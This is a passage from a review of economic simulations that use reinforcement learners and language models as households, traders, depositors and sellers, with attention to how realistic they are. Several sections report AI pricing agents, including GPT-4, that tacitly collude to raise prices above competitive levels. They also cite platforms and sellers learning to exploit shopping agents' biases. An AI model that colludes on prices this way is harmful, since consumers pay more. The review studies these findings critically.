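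Dou and colleagues call the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". As noise increases, profits first fall because the trigger stops working, then rise again because the bias gets stronger. Under both routes, prices reflect less information and the market becomes less liquid.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the finance writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. This is a fair complaint about the second route, which Dou and colleagues concede might not count as collusion in Calvano's sense, but other investors lose money whatever it is called. The evidence for the first route has a more serious gap. Dou and colleagues checked that small changes of strategy would not be profitable, which leaves open whether a trader could profit from a very different plan, as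 the firms in Calvano's market could.

Learning was also extremely slow, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods, or about eight months to 1,600 years of trading once a second around the clock. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds already train such programs in simulated markets. The second route may survive a change of partner better than the pricing algorithms' coordination did, because each trader has its own bias against aggressive trading, but this needs testing.

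### Workers and a tax planner that learn together

Workers in the Dosi model keep looking for jobs even when benefits equal wages. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because workers can learn that working leaves them no better off. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained workers to maximise their own well-being after tax while training a planner to set taxes that maximise a measure of social welfare. Both the workers and the planner used deep neural networks.

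One such measure multiplies total income by an equality score between 0 and 1. If income is 100 and equality is 0.5 without taxes, the score is 50. A moderate tax that reduces income to 90 but raises equality to 0.7 scores 63, while a heavy tax that reduces income to 60 and raises equality to 0.95 scores 57. The planner has to find the tax with the highest score without advance information about how workers will respond.

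Training the workers and the planner together is even less stable than training two sellers, because each new tax changes what workers should do, which in turn changes the best tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Zheng and colleagues let workers adapt to random taxes before the planner started learning. In a simple economy where a formula by Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax, the planner found the same answer to within statistical noise. In a more complex one, where workers move around and gather resources, its taxes gave a better trade-off between equality and productivity than the alternatives, including Saez's formula. An earlier version of Zheng and colleagues' work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports that the planner's taxes performed well even when workers behaved strategically.

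Matching Saez's formula is good evidence that the method can solve a tax problem, but not that the simulated workers respond to taxes as people do. They can react only in ways the program allows, so the planner will not account for emigration or hidden income unless the program includes them. The ranking of taxes also depends on the chosen measure of welfare. The moderate tax ranks highest under the equality score above, but a planner that maximised only total income would choose no tax. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies in the real world.

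### Learning firms in a whole economy

*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing macroeconomic model with 1,000 workers and 100 consumer-goods firms, and replaces between 1 and 20 of those firms with Q-learners. The other firms follow a simple rule. For example, a firm that sells out while charging less than average raises its price. A learner sees how its price compares with the average and how its output compares with demand, then changes its price, its output or both. Its reward is its profit, with a large penalty for bankruptcy.

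A single learning firm's strategy depends on how many shops each household visits. If households visit only two, the firm produces little and charges very high prices, because some customers have nowhere else to spend their money. If households visit five, the firm prices just below its competitors and sells a lot, which drives some competitors into bankruptcy.

Brusatin and colleagues then added more learners, with households visiting five shops. When all learners shared one table, a pair of learners still undercut the market, but three or more had to charge ordinary prices and produce moderate amounts. When each had its own table, they split into groups. With 15 learners, some undercut the market, some followed it and a few charged high prices, and together they earned more than learners with a shared table.

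Total output was higher than in the original model regardless of how many firms learned, but it did not keep rising as more did. It was highest when 7 to 15 learners shared a table. The economy became less stable when learners undercut other firms and more stable when they charged market prices. It was always less stable when learners had separate tables than when they shared one, though the difference shrank as more firms learned.

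These effects probably depend on the firms that don't learn. Their rule never changes, however often a learner drives them out of business, and they always make up at least 80% of the market. The experiment is a good test of what happens when a few firms use better software than the rest, but it provides little evidence about an economy in which every firm learns. *ABIDES-Economist* (2024) describes a simulator that could help researchers study such an economy, because households, firms, the government and the central bank can all learn in it. Its two demonstrations, however, are hypothetical scenarios. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in their survey of such work, *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, that simulations with validated economic mechanisms remain rare.

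### What a trained agent stands for

A Q-learner is a poor model of a person. Someone who sets a price every day for 40 years makes about 14,600 decisions, a small fraction of the number Calvano's algorithms needed. In early laboratory experiments, two human sellers often colluded without communicating, three rarely did and four almost never did, although some later experiments found more collusion. By comparison, four algorithms still made more than half of the possible extra profit. Camerer and Ho found that people also learn from the payoffs of actions they didn't take, which a standard Q-learner doesn't do. Asker and his co-authors showed that this difference alone can determine whether prices are high, so a modeller who used Q-learners to represent shopkeepers might find market power that human shopkeepers wouldn't have.

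The case for treating a reinforcement learning agent as an ideal optimiser is only slightly better. The AI Economist's planner fits that description in the simple economy, where Zheng and colleagues could compare its taxes with a known solution. But the pricing algorithms missed large profits, and the traders in noisy markets did well because of their errors. Brusatin and colleagues call their learners "fully rational", which seems too strong for firms that observe only two numbers and treat every competitor as part of the environment.

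Reinforcement learners are most convincing as models of other software. Dou and colleagues note that American regulators have approved a NASDAQ order type that uses reinforcement learning, and argue that such traders need their own theory because they don't simply mimic people. But the model still has to match the software that firms use. There is little evidence that Q-learning is common in pricing, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, and companies seldom reveal their methods. Stephanie Assad and co-authors found signs of collusion among German petrol stations after pricing algorithms became widely available in 2017, but their study doesn't show how the algorithms worked. Regulators could find out by demanding the programs and testing them, as Calvano and colleagues suggest, which they couldn't do with a human manager.

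## Language models as households, savers and depositors, 2023 to 2026

A Q-learner needs many attempts before it behaves sensibly, and its table covers only the situations its programmer listed. A large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, can respond at once to almost any situation described in words. Since 2023, researchers have used language models instead of written rules or trial-and-error learning to make simulated people's decisions.

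To turn a language model into an agent, a modeller writes a prompt, the text that the model responds to. The prompt usually gives the agent a persona, with traits such as an age, a job or a political view. It also describes the agent's current situation and lists the actions it can take. The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the program has to store each agent's history and include it in the next prompt. The program checks that the model's answer is a permitted action and then updates the agent's state, as it would after applying a written rule. One language model can make the decisions for every household in a simulated economy, because the households differ only in their prompts.

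### Homo silicus

Economists study *Homo economicus*, the rational person of textbook theory, by assuming an income, preferences and information and working out what that person would choose. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) propose studying a language model, which they call *Homo silicus*, in the same way. Their first draft used now-obsolete versions of GPT-3, but the results below come from a February 2026 revision that uses newer models.

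In a 1986 survey, about 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question, giving it six political personas from socialist to libertarian, and also tried increases to $16, $40 and $100. Left-leaning agents always called the increase to $20 unfair, right-leaning agents were more tolerant, and larger increases generally seemed less fair. These patterns are plausible, but the answers varied less than those of real socialists or libertarians would. In about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers were identical.

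Without personas, the models were poor substitutes for people. In games where one player chooses how to divide money between two, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the largest total, and Llama 3 70B was more selfish. Human players were more divided. But the models almost perfectly followed prompts that gave them a persona, such as "You only care about your own payoff", so Horton and colleagues mixed personas until the group's choices resembled those of the human players. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% selfish agents, 37% who wanted the largest total and 10% who wanted equality. On a different set of games, the mixtures had an average squared error of 0.094 across the four models, compared with 0.182 for agents without personas.

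More capable language models can behave less like people. Suppose 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 each, the rest are empty, and a person receives the average, a certain $2.50. In experiments by Oprea, people still tended to overvalue such offers when few boxes contained money and undervalue them when most did, as they do with lotteries. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku made similar mistakes, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek usually gave the exact value unless the prompt described the agent as very bad at maths. Researchers who switch to a more capable model may therefore have to instruct it to make human errors.

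In another test, 43 models chose between two applicants for a dishwashing job. A minimum wage of $15 led them to hire slightly more experienced workers, as real employers had done in an experiment by Horton. The prompt required the models to hire someone, so the test can't show whether a minimum wage reduces employment. Horton and colleagues think such results still need to be confirmed with real people. They see simulation mainly as a cheap way to try experiments and find ideas, which makes it closer to economic theory than to data.

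### One household's month in EconAgent

Horton and colleagues' agents mostly answer single questions. Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *EconAgent*, put language-model agents into an economy, where 100 households decide every month for 20 years whether to work and how much to spend. GPT-3.5 Turbo, in its version of June 2023, made all the decisions. One of the published prompts is for Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York. His month goes as follows, with an invented answer from the model:

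1. The program writes the prompt. Mills can expect to earn $84,144.58 this month, slightly less than last month. He has savings of $12,456.42, his bank pays 3% interest, and a unit of essential goods costs $135.82. The prompt also contains his recent spending and the tax brackets.
2. The model returns two numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.02. One is his willingness to work and the other is the share of his money he wants to spend. Suppose they are 0.90 and 0.60.
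3. The program draws a random number that gives Mills a 90% chance of working. Suppose he works. His 168 hours add 168 units to the economy's stock of goods.
4. He pays about $28,200 in tax. The government divides all tax revenue equally, and if his share is the same as last month, he gets back about $6,400. With his savings, he now has about $74,700.
5. He tries to spend 60% of it, or $44,800, which buys 330 units if the stock is large enough.

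If households together want 20% more goods than are available, the price rises by a random amount of up to 1.7% and wages by up to 0.8%. Once a year, a formula sets the interest rate from inflation and unemployment. The program includes the previous month's exchange in each new prompt. Every quarter, it prompts the model to reflect on recent changes in the economy and keeps the answer for later decisions.

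### What EconAgent reproduced

After the third year, inflation in EconAgent stayed between −5% and 5%, and unemployment was generally between 2% and 12%. Li and colleagues compared these results with simulations in which households followed rules adapted from Lengnick's model or a 2011 model by Delli Gatti and co-authors, or were reinforcement learners based on the AI Economist. In these other simulations, inflation sometimes exceeded 20%, and the reinforcement learners' unemployment rate was around 46%.

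Li and colleagues also looked for the Phillips curve, the tendency for wages to rise more slowly when unemployment is high, and Okun's law, the tendency for output to grow more slowly when unemployment rises. In EconAgent, the correlations were −0.619 for the Phillips curve and −0.918 for Okun's law. With the rule-based households, the Phillips curve was reversed, and wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was higher.

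This comparison puts the older models at a disadvantage. EconAgent has no firms, so Li and colleagues could not use the original rules for finding work and wrote their own formula. They acknowledge that both older models partly reproduce such regularities in their original settings. Without firms, anyone who wants to work can do so, and the unemployment rate measures how many households chose not to. In the next prompt, however, Li and colleagues tell such a household that it "became unemployed".

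In a further experiment, they added a sentence about the national emergency of March 2020 to the prompts, and simulated unemployment surged. GPT-3.5's training text almost certainly included reports of the jobs Americans lost that spring, so the surge doesn't show that the model could predict the effects of a new shock.

### Households that toss a coin

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, rebuilt EconAgent's economy and had households decide whether to work by tossing a coin. The Okun correlation was −0.998, stronger than with GPT-3.5. Output in this economy depends only on how many people work, so it must fall when fewer work. EconAgent's match with Okun's law is therefore no evidence about how its households behave.

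The Phillips curve depends on behaviour. Li and colleagues attribute it to households spending less when unemployment is high, which leaves goods unsold and holds wages down. Itkin found that this effect alone could bring the correlation only to about −0.43. The correlation could reach −0.80 if households are more willing to work when prices rise, so that is the more likely explanation.

Itkin then collected several thousand decisions from DeepSeek-chat, a newer model, and fitted two short formulas to them, one for work and one for spending. The table shows the Phillips correlation in economies of 100 households that followed these formulas.

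| How DeepSeek-chat answered | Plain wording about inflation | Stronger wording about inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| After reasoning step by step | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Reasoning made the curve clearly negative. Without it, stronger wording made the curve disappear. Related models produced correlations of −0.78 and −0.84 with the same reasoning prompt. The correlation also varied with the number of households. With a short prompt, it was −0.34 for 20 households and −0.61 for 500. *Shachi* (2025) reports that the economies also behaved differently from one another when EconAgent was rerun with GPT-4o-mini and other models. A correlation close to EconAgent's −0.619 therefore reveals little about real households, because another model or prompt would have given a different number.

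### Depositors in a bank run

In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) withdrew more than $40 billion in a day while alarm spread on Twitter. SVB failed, and First Republic failed in May. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates these two banks and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. In each round, which represents about four hours, GPT-4.1 mini decides whether each depositor withdraws everything or stays, and can write a short post.

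The prompt includes the depositor's tolerance for risk, whether insurance covers the deposit, the bank's finances and its estimated chance of default. It also includes the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round and recent posts by the depositor's contacts. If the model returns anything other than "withdraw" or "stay", the program records "stay". A few depositors have very many contacts, consistent with data on who retweeted whom. Links also run between banks, with far more between SVB and First Republic than between SVB and the regional bank.

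A bank pays depositors from its cash first, then sells long-term assets at a loss. SVB gets 85 cents for every dollar of assets it sells. If a share *w* of depositors withdraws, the bank's estimated chance of default changes by 0.15*w* − 0.01(1 − *w*). SVB starts at 5%. If a fifth of its depositors withdraw, this rises to 5% + 3% − 0.8% = 7.2%, and all its depositors see the new figure in the next round. A bank fails when it can't pay or when total withdrawals reach a limit, which is 25% of deposits for SVB and 35% for First Republic.

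In the main run, SVB failed first, First Republic followed, and the regional bank lost only 6% of its deposits. The withdrawal rate was 81.3% for uninsured depositors and 34.5% for insured ones. Both rates exceed the 30% of deposits that left SVB, so they probably count withdrawal requests, which the program fulfils only up to a limit each round. The order of failures matches reality, but Rajan and Ruaño wrote part of it into the scenario. SVB's chance of default rises on a schedule, and the program weakens bad news from SVB by 80% before it reaches the regional bank's depositors. The main run also used only one random seed.

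Based on 4,900 runs with different settings, Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point in how strongly SVB's troubles raise fears about First Republic. They write that First Republic usually survives when this strength is below about 0.10 and usually fails when it is higher. Their figures make the threshold look less sharp. With the networks at their normal settings, First Republic failed in 65% of runs at a strength of zero and in 85% at 0.30, a difference of only four runs out of 20. Their evidence that risks combine is better. First Republic failed in 20% of runs with only the links between banks, 5% with only the networks within banks, and 65% with both.

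The researchers checked GPT-4.1 mini's choices as a simulated depositor only against people's first choices in one laboratory experiment. As the riskier of two banks became more fragile, the model moved towards the safer one and withdrew early more often, as people did, but its choices varied less. The researchers call their work a proof of concept and warn that the results depend on the prompt.

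That warning matters because the published prompt lists reasons to withdraw, including worried neighbours and many withdrawals in the last round, so a simulated depositor who panics when others panic is partly following instructions. When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula, the order of failures and the tipping point stayed the same. They conclude that the language model mainly adds variety and posts that people can read.

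### What households expect and spend

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict the beliefs of particular households. It gave 13 models a household's background, its earlier survey answers and recent economic data, and asked them to predict the household's next answer. The 32 tasks use six American surveys. The three tasks about the wider economy include expected inflation over one year and over five to ten years, and how people revise their forecasts after a surprise.

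On these three tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ranked as high on average as gradient-boosted trees, a statistical method that Huang and colleagues trained separately for each task. The models did worse at predicting the probabilities that people attach to different outcomes, such as high inflation or losing a job. None beat the assumption that a household repeats its last answer. Households repeated their answers in more than a quarter of cases, and the models changed the answer too often. Simulated households with this fault would probably react too much to economic news.

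Even the newest models misjudge how households respond to extra income. One survey asked people how much of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or give away. The median household answered 5%, while Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30% to 40%. A simulation that relied on these models could greatly overstate how much a lasting tax cut would raise spending. The size of the error is uncertain, though, because total spending depends on the average response, not the median, and people may not do what they say in surveys.

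*S²-MAS* (2026) reports the opposite error, with households spending too little. In this simulation, a trained model with nine billion parameters divides each household's money between consumption and cash. It allocated 25.8% to consumption on average, while a perfectly rational rule would have allocated 38.4% in the same situations. The model scored well at predicting annual consumption, but when households received an extra 229 yuan over three months, they spent less than they would have without it.

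### An artificial society

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a society of tens of thousands of language-model agents that is open to the public. The agents need food and rest, study to qualify for better jobs, and make goods from fixed recipes. They buy and sell through an automated market maker, a program whose prices move with every trade. Users can set their agents' goals. Other agents keep changing prices and supplies, so a plan may become impossible before an agent carries it out. A program therefore checks each planned series of actions against the society's rules, and repairs or replaces it if a step would fail.

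Returns on the society's goods had fat tails and clustered volatility, but the tails were far fatter than is typical for shares, with a median excess kurtosis of 137. Better-educated agents also tended to be richer, with a rank correlation of 0.65, as expected given that the designers had made education a condition for better jobs. Users also influence what their agents do, so the language model may not be the only source of these patterns.

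### Cost, scale and hybrid designs

One EconAgent run took two hours and cost about $30 for 24,000 household decisions, or about an eighth of a cent each. At that price, a three-year forecast with Poledna and colleagues' model of Austria would cost about $66 million if each of the country's 8.8 million people made one decision a quarter in all 500 runs. Itkin paid about a tenth as much per decision for DeepSeek-chat, and at that rate the forecast would still cost about $6 million. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) notes that simulations with language models typically have a few hundred or a thousand agents, and rarely more than a million.

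Modellers can reduce the cost by letting only some agents act in each period or by using the language model only for some roles. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), a language model decides how much households work and spend, while written rules control the firm and the government. *SimCity* (2025) uses a language model for all of these roles and for the central bank, so it needs more requests. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) adapts Schelling's neighbourhood model so that a single agent uses a language model to classify its neighbours, while all the others follow the usual rule. Researchers can then measure how much one such agent adds to the cost and how it affects reliability.

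Itkin's formulas need no language model during the simulation. DeepSeek-chat made 6,000 decisions in advance for $0.67, and a laptop could then simulate any number of households. To predict totals, Itkin treats the whole population as copies of one average agent. This works well when everyone reacts to the same information, such as the inflation rate, because the error halves whenever the population quadruples. When agents react to their neighbours, as Rajan and Ruaño's depositors do, the error may not shrink at all as the population grows.

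Small language models are another cheap option. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion parameters, on about 100,000 survey records and averaged 16 of its predictions for each question. On the kinds of numerical question it had trained on, its error was 13% lower than if one assumed no change, compared with 11% lower for Fable 5.1. Training also improved its predictions of how households respond to policies and shocks, which Huang and colleagues had left out of the training data, but the error was still 13% higher than if one assumed no response.

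## Language models as traders and sellers, 2023 to 2026

Researchers put language models into simulated markets for two reasons. Some want stand-ins for human traders, in the spirit of *Homo silicus*, so they count it as a failure when a model trades unlike people. Others want to know what happens when AI agents themselves trade and set prices, so they report such behaviour as a finding. Han and colleagues want simulated economies to serve both purposes, so that people could try out policies in them and developers could look for dangers such as collusion before releasing an AI agent.

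Early results were mixed. In *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024), traders on a simulated exchange reacted plausibly to an interest rate cut and an inflation shock. But in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, the language models failed to reach the competitive equilibrium that people reach. Thirty years earlier, Gode and Sunder's random traders had captured almost all the gains from trade.

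### An exchange run by prompts

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a stock market with an order book in which GPT-4o makes the traders' decisions. Each trader normally starts with $1 million and 10,000 shares. Each round, a share pays a dividend of $0.40 or $2.40 with equal probability, so $1.40 on average, and cash earns 5%. The fundamental value of a share is therefore $1.40/0.05 = $28.

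A trader's strategy is a sentence or short paragraph in the prompt, such as "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies." Each round, the program adds recent prices, the orders waiting in the book and the trader's holdings. GPT-4o returns a valuation, a price forecast and any orders. Language models respond too slowly for continuous trading, so the program collects a round's orders and processes them in random sequence.

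In one pair of experiments, eight agents traded for 15 rounds. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28. When it started at $56, it stayed well above $28. Lopez-Lira suggests that the agents correct undervaluation better than overvaluation, but the mix of agents could also explain this, since two of the eight were prompted to be optimists and none to be pessimists. The result may also be unstable, because a sample prompt in the same paper shows a market that opened at $56 and traded at $28 one round later.

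The traders followed their prompts even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira also varied the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the fundamental value, and found that "value investors" bought when the price was below fundamental value and sold when it was above, while "momentum traders" paid more attention to recent trends. This makes GPT-4o a convenient way to program a trader in plain English. But the results are weak evidence about how people trade, because the modeller decided in advance who follows trends. Small changes in temperament can also have extreme effects. Vidler found that even a slight aversion to trading stopped all trade in another simulated market.

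### Bubbles in markets designed for people

In some laboratory markets, people can calculate exactly what a share is worth and still produce bubbles. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) repeated one such experiment with 20 copies of the same language model in each market. Each period, a share pays 0.7 on average and cash earns 5%. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. These terms make a share worth 14 throughout.

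In 19 markets with human traders, the average price had a typical error (root mean squared) of about 21. The error was below 1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 had the largest error of the six models, at about 5. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and crash. Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the share well below 14, which is neither humanlike nor sensible. Henning and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use language models to mimic human markets.

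That conclusion depended on the choice of models. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in a similar market lasting 20 periods. The typical error was about 0.03 for DeepSeek V3 but more than 10 for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The later Llama 3.3 70B had a typical error of only 0.2.

Ouyang and Sui's traders also expected recent price rises to continue, as human investors tend to, and acted on their forecasts more consistently than people do. The traders were more likely to sell when they held a gain, which Ouyang and Sui interpret as the disposition effect, people's habit of selling winners too early. This evidence is less clear because Ouyang and Sui treat the shares that traders start with as if they had been bought at 14. A trader who has bought no more therefore has a "gain" whenever the share is overpriced, which is a good time to sell. Ouyang and Sui control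 for traders' price forecasts, but that may not remove the problem.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used the Amsterdam forecasting experiment in which human markets had hit the upper limit of 1,000. Cars Hommes, who ran the original, is one of the authors. Six agents forecast the next price, and the current price is

(average forecast + 3)/1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% the interest rate. The fundamental value is 60. The table shows some of the 15 models, with a bubble defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

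| Forecasters | Markets | Share with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods from start to peak | Periods for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 617% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 26% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 0% | – | – |

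Five of the 15 models formed bubbles, three priced the asset at or very near 60, and the other seven did neither. Saxena and colleagues think models form bubbles only at a middling level of ability, when they can extrapolate a trend but can't work out that 3/0.05 is 60. They support this with the finding that Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when they switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

Qwen3-14B matches human behaviour more closely than rational expectations does, but its bubbles grow much faster and deflate more slowly than people's. A modeller using it in place of people would also need a reason for choosing it besides its fit, because a model's behaviour in one market may not carry over to another. GPT-4o Mini badly mispriced the share in Ouyang and Sui's market but formed no bubbles in this one.

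When Saxena and colleagues put one of the sensible models, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini, among five Qwen3-14B agents, it began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend, much as traders do in Brock and Hommes's model. An agent that keeps forecasting 60 in such a market can earn nothing. If the other five forecast 100, the average forecast is 93.3 and the price is about 92, and forecasts that miss by more than 7 earn nothing. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts and earned 536 per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. It also made the market more volatile, while GPT-5 Mini made it less volatile.

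### Testing a market with a false price path

Other simulators model whole stock markets. According to *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), the simulator TwinMarket reproduces fat tails, clustered volatility and crashes. Many models that don't use language models also reproduce these patterns, and a simulated market could match them all even if its traders ignored the news.

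Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models*, propose a more demanding test and try it on TwinMarket. At the start of each simulated day, they show every trader a reference level for the share index, without telling anyone to aim for it. In one run, the reference levels come from the index's real history. In another, they are its mirror image, so if the real index rose from 1,000 to 1,080, the reference level falls from 1,000 to 920. A score between 0 and 1 measures how closely the simulated price follows the reference levels.

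If traders have no other information, they cannot tell which path is real. The average of the two scores then measures whether the market can produce a given path at all, and the gap between them shows a built-in preference for one direction. Once traders also see news or company data, the overall scores lose this meaning, because traders may act on that information instead of the announcement. But traders who use the news should follow the real path more closely than the false one.

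Niu and colleagues ran five markets based on Chinese industry indices, each with ten traders. Without outside information, the average score was 0.894 when three of the traders were technical traders, who study past prices, and seven studied fundamentals. It was only 0.358 when all ten were technical traders. With news, the real path scored 0.831 and the false one 0.782. That gap of 0.049 is close to the typical gap of 0.042 without any information in the least biased setting. The traders may therefore have got little from the news, although five small markets are not enough to be sure.

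### When many traders share a model

Traders' mistakes partly cancel out if they are independent. Suppose 1,000 traders each misjudge a share's value with a standard deviation of 10%. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average error is about 0.3%. If they use the same language model, and any two traders' errors have a correlation of 0.5 as a result, the standard deviation is about 7%, and adding more traders hardly reduces it. Lopez-Lira warns that shared models could destabilise markets in this way, but does not measure the effect.

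Some evidence supports the worry. Henning and colleagues found less variety among copies of a model than among people. In Saxena and colleagues' single-model markets, 14 of the 15 models either always or never produced a bubble. Copies of a model usually disagreed a little, but not enough to change the outcome. Ouyang and Sui also enlarged or shrank bubbles by changing the prompt. A company that changed the model or standard prompt behind thousands of trading agents might therefore change how they all trade at once. The gap between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 suggests that the change could be large, though in that case it would have been an improvement.

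But traders that share a model don't always herd away from fundamental value. Six copies of Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at exactly 60. Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent bubbles either. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets with six different models, and about half had bubbles, even though only two of the models formed bubbles on their own. Some of these bubbles began after 25 quiet periods. When Ouyang and Sui paired two models, the mixture was sometimes calmer than the more bubble-prone model alone and sometimes just as bad.

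In a demonstration from November 2025, Lopez-Lira let agents post messages. Two "influencers" promoted a share worth $28, and four "herd followers" bought it. The price reached $30.80, then fell back after the influencers changed their message. This is weak evidence that the agents naturally tend to herd, because the prompts assigned their roles.

None of these experiments puts people and language models in the same market. They also use assets whose value a capable model can calculate with one division. Real shares are harder to value, so the best models may not behave as well when trading them, and a mistake they all share would be harder to spot.

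### Two sellers and a few lines of prompt

Language models can also do harm as sellers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 the pricing problem that Calvano and colleagues had given to Q-learners. A separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price for 300 periods. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to seek the highest long-run profit, both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written for itself the period before. The prompt did not include the demand formula, any suggestion to collude or the fact that the rival was a computer.

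Fish and colleagues compared two pricing-agent prompts that differ by a few lines, running each 21 times. The first repeats that the agent should not do anything that undermines profit. The second encourages risky or aggressive experiments and mentions that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly level, and the firms' joint profit was close to a monopolist's.

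Fish and colleagues measured these prices over the last 50 periods, so the agents had reached them within 250 periods. If prices are set hourly, that is about ten days, compared with 97 years for the Q-learners. This speed removes the main practical objection to the earlier result. Regulators also face a problem, because a manager could write either prompt in good faith.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the next price, which rose substantially. This shows that the notes influence prices. It is weaker evidence that fear of retaliation influences them, because the inserted sentences also advised against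 sharp price cuts or constant undercutting, and an agent could have just followed that advice.

Calling this "collusion" may also overstate GPT-4's skill. A price above the monopoly level reduces the firms' joint profit, so some agents may just have been reluctant to cut prices, although customers pay more either way. Fish and colleagues report in an August 2026 revision that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, for firms with unequal demand and for firms that use different pricing algorithms.

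*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms chose how much of several products to sell. The firms divided the market by specialising, without communicating directly. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies collusion between sellers that run different language models.

Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have already adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

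### Agents that shop for people

If customers also use AI agents, those agents could in principle compare every offer and force prices down. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, tested how well such agents shop. In the larger version, 100 customer agents look for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The agents can search, exchange messages, make offers and pay.

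Each customer wants particular items and features, such as a taco plate and outdoor seating, and values a complete match at twice the average price. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who gets everything for $18 gains $40 − $18 = $22. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses $18.

When the program gave each shopping agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest business with the right items and ignores the other features.

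When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

*Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploited shopping agents' biases and harmed consumers, without any agreement between them.

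### An economy that did not pay as announced

Modellers know the rules of a simulation because they wrote them. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) studies AITRAP, a public platform where this was not the case. It opened in October 2026 with 22 agents, each running a different language model. The agents earn credits by adding steps to chains of reasoning, and they produced about 96,000 steps in nine days.

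On 21 October, the platform announced a tenfold reward for steps that other agents build on. The actual bonus was 180 credits, close to ten times the usual 20, but the code paid it only if a step met four conditions designed to prevent abuse. Lei and Lei examined 354 candidate steps and found that the step built on top also had to attract a follow-up of its own. None of the 301 candidates that failed this requirement received the bonus. Of the 53 that met it, 36 received the bonus, and Lei and Lei could not explain why the other 17 did not. An agent that relied on the announcement would have misjudged which steps earn the bonus.

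The four most active agents' share of activity fell from 97.2% to 49.4% between 19 and 25 October, while the top ten's share stayed at 92% or more. The update that added the new reward also changed other rewards and the code that chose what some agents did next, so Lei and Lei don't claim to know what caused the fall.

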